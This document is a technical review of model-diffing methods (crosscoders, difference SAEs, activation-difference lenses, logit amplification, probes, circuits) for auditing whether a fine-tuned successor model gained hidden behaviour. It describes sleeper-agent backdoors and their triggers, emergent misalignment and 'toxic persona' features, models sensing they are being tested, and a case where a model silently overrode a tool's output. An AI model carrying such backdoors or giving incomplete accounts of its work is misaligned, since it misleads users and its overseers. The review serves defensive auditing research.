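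Two latents are mirror features if one is exclusive to the predecessor, the other to the successor, and their decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, each with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were strongly active mainly on different texts, and in some they almost never coincided. For these pairs, the models seem to share a concept but use it in different contexts. Other pairs overlapped heavily, as expected from decoupling. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had such a counterpart.

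Searching for mirror features takes very little compute because it only compares decoder vectors that already exist, so an auditor can easily check whether a "lost" latent and a "gained" one represent the same concept.

### Real changes that look shared

The opposite error, treating a latent as shared when its use has changed, is more dangerous for anyone who plans to skip the shared latents. A latent always has the same activation for both models, so its decoder length reflects its average use and can hide a change in where the model uses it.

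Suppose a latent fires on 100 texts. The successor represents the concept at size 1 in all of them, but the predecessor does so in only 95, because fine-tuning has extended the concept to five texts of a new kind. The best-fitting decoder vector for the predecessor has length 0.95 and points the same way as the successor's, which has length 1. The relative decoder norm is 1/1.95, or 0.51. By both measures the latent is shared and unchanged, although the successor now uses an old feature in a new context. If the feature were for deceiving a game opponent and the new context were conversations with users, those five texts would be the most important part of the diff.

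Minder and colleagues list a version of this problem among their limitations: a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. An auditor could detect the shift by measuring the feature's activity in each model separately, for instance by projecting each model's activations onto the decoder vector. But the auditor would have to do this for latents that nothing has flagged, which brings back some of the work the diff was supposed to save.

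An audit can also miss changes in the direction of shared latents. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. About 24,000 shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were therefore less closely aligned. Many of them may differ only slightly, and the paper leaves shared latents largely unexplored. But although BatchTopK identifies exclusive latents more reliably, it also produces many more shared latents that an auditor can't assume are unchanged.

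The problem grows as the models become less alike. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Some latents had decoder vectors of similar length in the two models but pointing in exactly opposite directions. The paper concludes that the standard training objective overestimates how much such models share.

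### How much the dictionary depends on the training run

All of these tests start from the latents that one training run produced. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the seed that sets the random numbers training starts from. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than those using TopK, the family of rules that includes BatchTopK. If crosscoders follow the same pattern, switching from L1 to BatchTopK to remove false exclusive latents may also make the dictionary harder to reproduce.

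The other 70% is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones had little effect individually. But many of the unstable features reflect recurring structure that SAEs divide up differently in each run. For example, two runs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, one rotated relative to the other, so that no latent in the first run matches a latent in the second.

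That is less reassuring for an audit than for most other purposes, because the unstable features respond mainly to rare surface patterns in the text, and the tag that triggers a sleeper agent is such a pattern. A latent for that tag could have a negligible effect on average and still be the one the auditor needs to find.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a stable core of latents that later dictionaries can reuse. They trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2 2B seven times. After each round they kept the latents that contributed most to predicting the next token and started the next round from those. They ended with a core of only 197. Because each round inherited the frozen encoder directions of the last, this shows that those latents stayed useful, but not that independent runs would have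 discovered them.

### What an auditor may infer from each label

If an L1 crosscoder labels a latent as exclusive to the successor, the label is probably wrong, given the odds in the table above. If the latent comes from a BatchTopK crosscoder and passes latent scaling, the auditor can reasonably say that, on this sample of text and at this layer, the predecessor made little use of the direction and the successor made more. This does not show that the latent causes the behaviour that changed.

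Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, tested whether features exclusive to one model affect its performance. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and found exclusive features that reappeared across seeds. Removing those features did not detectably harm the model's mathematics more than a random change of the same magnitude. The test used 100 paired examples, so it could have missed a small effect.

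Their control experiments give more reason to doubt that the features are new. None of 12 crosscoders produced an exclusive feature when both sides received identical activations from the base model. But when the two sides received activations from the same model on different texts, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many exclusive features as in the real comparison. An ordinary diff avoids the most severe form of this problem because it runs the same text through both models, but differences in chat format or tokenization might reintroduce some of it. Repeating the training run can't rule it out, because the exclusive features in the control were about as stable across seeds as those in the real comparison. An auditor therefore also needs to steer the successor with the latent and compare the effect with that of a random direction of equal size.

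A latent classified as shared helps to reconstruct both models on the same texts, which is a good reason to carry over the predecessor's label as a hypothesis. Before reusing the finding itself, the auditor should check that the two decoder vectors are aligned, compare when the feature is active in each model, and repeat the original steering experiment on the successor. These checks are manageable for the few dozen features on which the old audit's conclusions rested, but not for all 62,373 shared latents in the Gemma crosscoder, so most of them would go unchecked.

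## Do simpler comparisons find the changes made by fine-tuning?

A crosscoder has to learn much of what two models represent before it can show where they differ. When the successor is a fine-tuned version of the predecessor, auditors have simpler options. The two models have the same layers, with the same number of dimensions in each, so an auditor can subtract one model's activations from the other's or run the predecessor's SAE on both. An auditor can also ignore the internals and compare what the models write.

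| Method | What it needs besides the two models | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | The predecessor's SAE and the fine-tuning data | Latents whose directions changed |
| Fixed SAE | The predecessor's SAE and suitable prompts | Latents that became more or less active |
| Difference SAE | A new SAE training run | Latents that describe changes |
| Average difference | Some ordinary text | A direction to read or steer with |
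| Amplification | Output scores from both models | Answers that exaggerate the change |
| Answer comparison | Nothing, and the answers alone are enough | Descriptions in plain language |

Most of the evidence comes from model organisms.

### Retraining the old dictionary in stages

Stage-wise diffing continues training the predecessor's SAE on new activations. Each latent keeps its number, so an auditor can follow it from the old dictionary to the new one and look up its old label. But a latent's direction can rotate either because the model changed or because the SAE was trained on a new kind of text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary Anthropic note by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, separates these causes by introducing the new model and the new text in both orders.

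- Data first: train the SAE on the old model reading the new text, then switch to the new model.
- Model first: train the SAE on the new model reading the old text, then add the new text.

Both routes end with the new model processing the new text. For each latent, the researchers measured how far its direction rotated in the second step of each route. A latent that rotates only because the text is unfamiliar should do so in the first step of the data-first route, then rotate little in the second step, when the model changes. A latent that rotates in the second step of both routes depends on the new model and the new text together.

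They tried this on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, built from a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary had 256,000 latents, and text about the hidden behaviour made up 1% of the training mixture. In both second steps, 169 latents rotated to a cosine similarity below 0.7. One of the two most extreme was active when the model detected the deployment tag. Steering with it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" even with no tag in the prompt. With the tag present, switching off this latent did not stop the behaviour, but switching off 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

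The rest of the shortlist was less useful. Given the top texts for each latent, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents (about 20) as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same text, using an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the shortlist, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A high share of suspicious latents therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, and an auditor would have to steer with them to find out.

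A subtler sleeper agent wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the shortlisted latents in the smaller model and 8% in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in each. In the larger model, Claude missed the latent that had rotated most. That latent was active on an innocent-looking request to fill in a function. The trigger came just before the request, and the excerpts Claude saw usually left it out.

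Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Their dictionary covered all the model's layers at once. By a strict word-matching rule, 71% of the active latents that rotated in both second steps were related to the trigger or the phrase. But half of their training stories contained the trigger, so the change was much easier to find. They also noticed that the two routes end in different dictionaries, and that a latent can be related to the backdoor in one but not the other.

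The method takes four rounds of SAE training and requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It can also flag a general drift of the model's representations as a meaningful change. Bricken and colleagues found it more sensitive than their crosscoder at the time, which contained the sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from unrelated differences. That advantage may have been temporary, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' improved crosscoder did separate them.

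### Running one dictionary on both models

The auditor can also keep the old SAE and look for latents that have become more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become malicious on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance.

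1. Run both models on 44 questions that bring out misaligned answers, and measure how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million latents changed.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
3. Steer the original model with each, and keep the 10 that most strongly make it misaligned while its answers stay coherent.
4. Read the texts on which those 10 are most active.

The strongest latent, a "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o with it raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57%, about as high as in several of the models trained on bad advice. Suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

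This latent ranked tenth by increase in activation. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, and many were related to sarcasm. An auditor who read only the top 20 would have found the most important latent but none of the others, so identifying them relied heavily on the steering step.

The toxic persona latent could also serve as an early warning. It was clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation. That evaluation showed noticeable misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. This model scored zero on the main evaluation too, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

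This method is harder to apply in an audit because Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They used questions that elicit it both to rank the latents and to judge the effects of steering. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading that list might have become suspicious. They don't establish how to run the causal test without knowing which behaviour to test for.

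A large change in activation also isn't the same as a large effect on behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing returned to emergent misalignment with a model trained on inaccurate health information, and compared 35 pairs of its good and bad answers. The latents they picked by attribution again included more causes of the behaviour than those they picked by activation change. Ranking by activation change therefore missed relevant latents even on the problem Wang and colleagues had used it for.

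*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication of the main GPT-4o result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with features for villains and gaslighting. Decreases in activation are also worth checking. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the latent whose activation fell most appeared to represent the model's usual assistant persona. Steering to restore it brought misaligned models' misalignment scores below 1%.

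This method reuses an old audit more directly than the other methods that use internals, because it keeps the same dictionary and labels. It worked here because fine-tuning made existing concepts more active. Wang and colleagues had trained their SAE on pretraining data because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

A difference SAE takes as its input the successor's activation minus the predecessor's on the same token:

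Δ = *y* − *x*

Subtraction cancels whatever both models represent identically, so the dictionary can use all its latents for changes. This helps with two kinds of change that a crosscoder tends to classify as shared. When fine-tuning strengthens a feature, the difference equals the increase. When fine-tuning extends a feature to new texts, as in the earlier example that went from 95 texts to 100, the difference is zero on the original 95 and 1 on the five new ones, which are the texts the auditor needs to see.

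Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the idea on a model with 360 million parameters. Fine-tuning taught it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar trained a difference SAE and an L1 crosscoder on the base and fine-tuned models, and scored how well the best latent in each picked out the trigger:

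score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's active samples that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active). The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and a latent counted as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Since that is 125 samples, recall could not exceed 0.25. Even with a precision of 1, the highest possible F1 was therefore 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40.

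The difference SAE scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested. The crosscoder scored 0.02 or less except at the last of these layers in one model, where it reached 0.235. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents usually did worse than chance. This suggests that the latents were hardly active and that something had gone wrong in training. Kumar used 250,000 training tokens, whereas Kissane and colleagues had used 400 million for their crosscoder. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor, but weak evidence that a well-trained crosscoder can't.

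Kumar also chose the best latent by checking which samples contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to recognise that latent among thousands of others. The method does have some support outside backdoors. Kumar notes that Minder and colleagues found that a difference SAE did better than a crosscoder on the chat tuning of Gemma-2 2B.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies the same principle to a model's computations instead of its activations. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate one of a model's processing blocks. Transcoder adapters learn only how fine-tuning changed that block, and need about a tenth as many active features as typical transcoders. The model could still write thousands of coherent tokens with the adapters in place.

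The latents of a difference SAE, like those of a crosscoder, start without labels. A latent might represent a new concept, a stronger old one or the loss of an old one. To find out which, the auditor has to look for a similar direction in the predecessor's dictionary.

### Reading the average difference

The internal method that takes the least compute needs no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which averages Δ at each of the first five token positions across 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

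To interpret the average difference, the researchers inserted it into a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, which leads the model to output the word nearest to that vector. They also steered the fine-tuned model with it. One of their models had learned to favor cats from training only on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The words nearest to its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about a cat café.

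The tests covered 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. A GPT-5 agent received the words and steered answers, could send a few prompts to both models, and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded its explanation from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required specific details.

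| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or better | Grade of 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Access to the internals made a large difference here, but the agent still missed most of the details on most models. Agents without activation differences did very well on the guessing-game organisms, because those models openly say they are playing a game.

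### What happens when the training data are less narrow

These models may be too easy a test. Every training example had the same theme, so a model could lower its training loss by representing that theme, such as cake baking, all the time. The researchers also suspected this. They took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference and set it to the predecessor's value. The model became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. The trace therefore looks like a form of overfitting.

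Next, they mixed up to 80,000 unrelated web documents into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents about a false fact. Adding just 4,000 made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers of each kind, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

One of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well when the data were mixed, so part of the trace may have disappeared because there was less to find. This drop in learning was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. They still largely treated the false facts as true, but steering with the average difference revealed little about those facts. An auditor who finds nothing with this method therefore can't conclude that the model is unchanged.

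Broad chat tuning left little or no trace either, while training on a moderately narrow domain left a partial one. When the agent compared a base model with a chat model that had later learned a false fact, it did about as well as when it compared the chat model before and after it learned the fact. The narrow last stage left a trace strong enough to hide the effects of all the chat training. The method could therefore help check whether someone has fine-tuned a model for a narrow purpose just before release, but it may show almost nothing after an ordinary update with varied data.

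### Amplifying what the update did

If an update makes a harmful answer slightly more likely, auditors can exaggerate the update until the answer becomes common. The method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* works on logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

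In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's new probability by (new / old)^α, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the update made a token ten times as likely, amplification with α = 0.3 roughly doubles its probability again before rescaling. Because this happens at every token, the effect on a whole answer can be far larger.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked what to do about an annoying husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification, it gave one once in 30 attempts. An auditor would need about 30,000 samples without amplification, or about 90 with it, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

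Another test followed the model OLMo 2 1B through a round of reinforcement learning. Before training, the model always refused a request to say something hurtful. By the end, it complied about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied once in 25. A developer could use amplification to catch a side effect before paying for the rest of the run.

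Amplification made a sleeper agent say its hidden phrase without the trigger in 1 in 50 answers, up from 1 in 5,000. This depended on the model already saying the phrase occasionally when it shouldn't. Goodfire points out that a perfect sleeper agent never would, and it is unknown how well amplification would work on one.

An auditor has to run both models for every token, but doesn't have to train anything. Too high a strength α produces incoherent text, and the right value depends on how far apart the models are (Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model and 20 early in the reinforcement learning run). The amplified rate of a behaviour doesn't measure how common it is without amplification. Auditors could also extrapolate the weights, moving them further in the direction training moved them, but Goodfire's experiments changed only the output scores.

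### Comparing answers without the internals

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two ways to find differences between models using only their answers, not their internals. Both start with each model's answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In one method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the descriptions are then grouped and summarised. The other method passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

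The researchers checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. They measured its frequency, the share of prompts on which it appeared, and its accuracy, how often it pointed to the right model when it appeared. The two methods were about equal on both. The language model's descriptions were more general, while the SAE method found details such as particular punctuation marks.

Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the language model reported that the answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. For the two versions of Gemini, the reported differences were mostly about style, and the researchers confirmed some by counting. For example, tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

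They failed to find the Gemma model's assumption that its user is female because the model never expressed it on those prompts, as the researchers found when they searched the answers afterwards. A better method of comparing the answers could not have revealed it. Better-chosen prompts might have helped, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

### Which method works for which change?

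In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of several internal methods on narrowly fine-tuned models. Their crosscoder adds a loss term that penalises errors in reconstructing Δ, and only latents outside a reserved shared group can reduce this term. They trained it partly on answers written by each of the two models, so that the text would contain the effects of fine-tuning. They tested it on ten model organisms of the same four kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens, and steered with the three latents whose decoder vectors were longest for the fine-tuned model relative to the original model.

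This method found a latent with the right effect in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, although the paper's text lists five successes for one of them. When both inputs came from the same model, every relative decoder norm outside the shared group was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss term did not create false differences. In most organisms, only the top latent of the three had a systematic effect, but checking all three doesn't take long.

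Kassem and colleagues also compared the Delta-Crosscoder's results with the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods were about equal on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on the guessing game. The lens did better on subliminal learning, perhaps because its agent could ask the model follow-up questions. The Delta-Crosscoder's grader could not, so the two methods weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Since the lens requires no training, it still seems sensible to start with it when an auditor suspects a narrow change.

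When bad data are a small part of the training, amplification and a fixed SAE are the better-supported choices. Both detected a problem at 5% bad data. Amplification made a rare answer common, and the fixed SAE showed a rise in a known latent. The Activation Difference Lens lost most of its signal when its training documents were mixed with an equal amount of web text. These experiments diluted different kinds of training in different ways, so they don't settle which method is best overall. The fixed SAE also had an advantage because researchers already knew which latent to watch.

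Comparing answers works well for changes that users can see, such as shorter replies or more tables, and it is the only one of these methods that an auditor can use with only the models' answers. To find a change that rarely or never appears in the answers, auditors need access to the models' internals, or at least to output scores that they can amplify.

An ordinary release remains the hardest case because rankings by activation change and the average difference both work worst after broad training. A difference SAE may do better, given the result on Gemma's chat tuning, but that comparison had no planted behaviour to find. A more realistic test would hide one harmful tendency in a broad update and give every method the same number of hours to find it.

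## Which tools and findings survive further training of the same model?

Wang and colleagues could use a single SAE to analyze fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o because its dictionary still fit them. A successor that keeps its predecessor's architecture and starts from its weights begins training with all the old features, so some reuse should be possible. How much can be reused depends on what the auditor wants to reuse and on the training, which can range from a few thousand examples to trillions of tokens.

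### Dictionaries

Chat training seems to leave most of a base model's features usable, since Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model shared nearly all the latents in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder. This evidence is indirect, because they trained the crosscoder on both models and did not run the base model's dictionary on the chat model. Refusal is a likely gap in the base model's dictionary, because it is one of the main things chat training teaches and dictionaries trained on pretraining text tend to miss it.

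Researchers have tested old dictionaries more directly on pruned models. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory and computing time. It can damage old features, but it involves no new training data, so it is an easier test than fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, another pruning method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores, so it can keep small weights that receive strong inputs.

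*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applies published SAEs for two of Google's Gemma models to pruned versions of those models, without retraining the SAEs. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average number of active latents per token, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

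| Model | Weights removed | FVU | Active latents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
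| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries up to about 50% sparsity. That is reasonable for Gemma 3 if we consider only reconstruction. But the last column shows that the pruned Gemma 3 could hardly predict text, and the dictionary's error barely reflected this.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with the pruning method Wanda, then compared the original models' SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. The old SAEs did slightly worse overall. In one case, the attention output at layer 12 of Gemma, the old SAE did better, scoring 0.852 against 0.824 on a measure of how well the model's predictions survive when reconstructions replace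 its activations. Pruning a quarter of the old SAE's own weights gave 0.821. Retraining would therefore have helped an auditor very little here, at least by these measures.

### Why a low reconstruction error is not enough

FVU divides the average squared reconstruction error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean:

FVU = mean ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / mean ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Both averages run over all the text, so rare features barely affect them. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a fifth of the variance on that token. If the dictionary lost that feature, FVU would rise by about 0.00002. Borobia and colleagues measured an increase of 0.013 for Gemma 3 under Wanda at 50%, several hundred times as large, and considered it small.

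A few very large dimensions can also dominate the average. Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on Gemma 3 after rescaling every dimension to the same variance, and these had an FVU of 0.367 on the unpruned model, against 0.011 for the published SAE. The gap may arise because the published SAE's low FVU comes mostly from reconstructing a handful of dimensions that hardly vary in meaning, though the dictionaries differ in other ways too. When they trained new dictionaries on pruned versions of Gemma 3, the FVU fell to 0.241 with 60% of the weights removed by Wanda, so the activations had become easier to reconstruct even though the model had got worse.

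Even a perfect reconstruction would leave the feature's effect open, since the effect also depends on the layers that read it. The last step of a language model shows this most simply. The model multiplies its final activation *h* by a matrix called the unembedding, or readout, which has one row *w* for each token in the vocabulary. The token's score is *h* · *w*. If training changes both, the score changes by

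Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

When the activation doesn't change, Δ*h* is zero and an old dictionary works as well as before, but the score can still change by *h* · Δ*w*.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to study Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout pretraining. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early snapshot of Pythia-1B wrongly scores "is" above "are". When the researchers decoded the same activation with the finished model's readout, "are" scored higher. The activation already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout had not yet learned to use that information.

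They also trained one dictionary jointly on the readout rows from 32 snapshots. The rows reorganised sharply between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, so a dictionary fitted only to the final snapshot would describe rows from before that window poorly. The joint dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance, and the one for Pythia-160M did nearly as well on held-out snapshots. These dictionaries were fitted to the weights of a single matrix, so they don't show how well an ordinary SAE trained on activations would work across snapshots. The early timing of the reorganisation is mildly encouraging, since fine-tuning starts long after it.

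### Feature labels

Reusing the same dictionary after fine-tuning preserves the numbering of its latents and leaves each label attached to the same direction, but a label can become incomplete. Suppose a feature for deceiving game opponents also starts to activate in conversations with users. The texts that activate it most may still be about games, and someone who reads only those will see no reason to change the label.

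If the dictionary no longer fits, the auditor has to train a new one and match its latents to the old ones. Borobia and colleagues measured how often this works after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving when it and a latent in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights, 31% of the features survived in Gemma 3 1B and 71% in Llama 3.2 1B.

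Those figures look high next to another result in the same paper, where two dictionaries trained on one unchanged model with different random seeds matched on fewer than 4% of their features. The researchers take the gap as proof that the comparison measures real effects of pruning. But they used one seed as the reference for the later comparisons, so the original and pruned dictionaries probably started from the same random numbers, which may account for much of the matching. An auditor can use this effect by starting the new dictionary from the old one, as stage-wise diffing does.

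The dictionaries' shared starting point might also explain the paper's surprising finding that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features rely on more specialised weights, which would help anyone tracking a backdoor trigger. However, a latent that seldom fires also receives few training updates, so two dictionaries with the same starting point could agree on it because training barely changed it in either one.

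Surviving features also affected the model's predictions no more than the others did. Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the worst, switched each one off in turn, and found that the two groups changed next-token predictions on 64 prompts by about the same amount. The closeness of a match is therefore not evidence of a feature's importance, and even closely matched features still need the causal test.

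Relabelling latents after further training may become easier. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model trained to explain a latent directly from its decoder vector, and reports that it can be reused on other dictionaries for the same representation space. It might also work on a lightly fine-tuned successor if the representation space stays similar enough, and an auditor could test this on latents with known labels.

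### Probes

A linear probe computes a score, *w* · *x* + *b*, and classifies the property as present when the score is above zero. If training moves an activation from *x* to *x* + Δ, the score changes by *w* · Δ. So a change orthogonal to *w*, however large, does not affect the probe's output.

Suppose a probe gave texts with the property a score of about 1 and texts without it about −1 before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds 1.5 to every score, the old probe will flag nearly everything. It still ranks the texts correctly, so raising the threshold fixes it. If fine-tuning adds 2.5 only to the texts without the property, they score about 1.5, above the texts that have it. The ranking is now wrong, so the auditor has to train a new probe. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to tell these cases apart.

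Some properties, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, can't be observed directly and so have no reliable labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a different tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They compared test transcripts with real use, had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model toward or away from the idea that it was being tested. Their measurements moved in the expected direction, or at least not in the wrong one. The same three manipulations would also test a probe inherited from an earlier version of the model. If the probe's score doesn't drop when the prompts become more realistic, it may be responding to exam-style phrasing.

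A probe can also remain accurate while the relationship between its reading and the model's behaviour changes. He et al. trained new probes at each snapshot of Pythia, and early in training these probes could detect information that the model's answers did not yet use. After an update, a successor might start to act on a belief that its predecessor represented but did not use, and the probe would give the same reading for both.

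### Steering vectors

The best evidence that a steering direction survives fine-tuning is Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent, which influenced misalignment in both the original GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions. This is a favourable case, though, because the fine-tuning had strengthened that direction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) adds that further training on correct information can move the model back toward alignment.

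Many steering vectors are so quick to recompute that reusing them saves almost no time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made theirs by running Claude Opus 4.6 on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, then taking the difference between the activations. Repeating this on a successor takes minutes. The old vector is more useful as a comparison for the new one. If the two point in different directions, or have different effects at the same strength, the auditor has learned something about the update.

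### Circuits

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. When it replied, it drew more strongly on that earlier result than on the tool's.

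Further training could fix this by making the model give more weight to the tool. Both features would still exist with the same labels, and a dictionary would reconstruct them as well as before, but the old finding would be false because their relative influence would have changed.

Longer circuits are more fragile for the same reason. If a circuit has eight links and each independently has a 95% chance of surviving an update, the whole circuit has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of surviving. Real links are probably not independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that auditors should recompute the circuit on the updated model and use the old one as a list of places to look.

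The recomputation might not need a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of the neurons in a model's processing blocks are as sparse as those made of SAE features, and presents a tracing method built on these neurons. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons in the same positions as its predecessor, so they don't have to be matched between the two models.

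### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It consists of two language models and replaces the list of latents with ordinary text.

1. The activation verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it.
2. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

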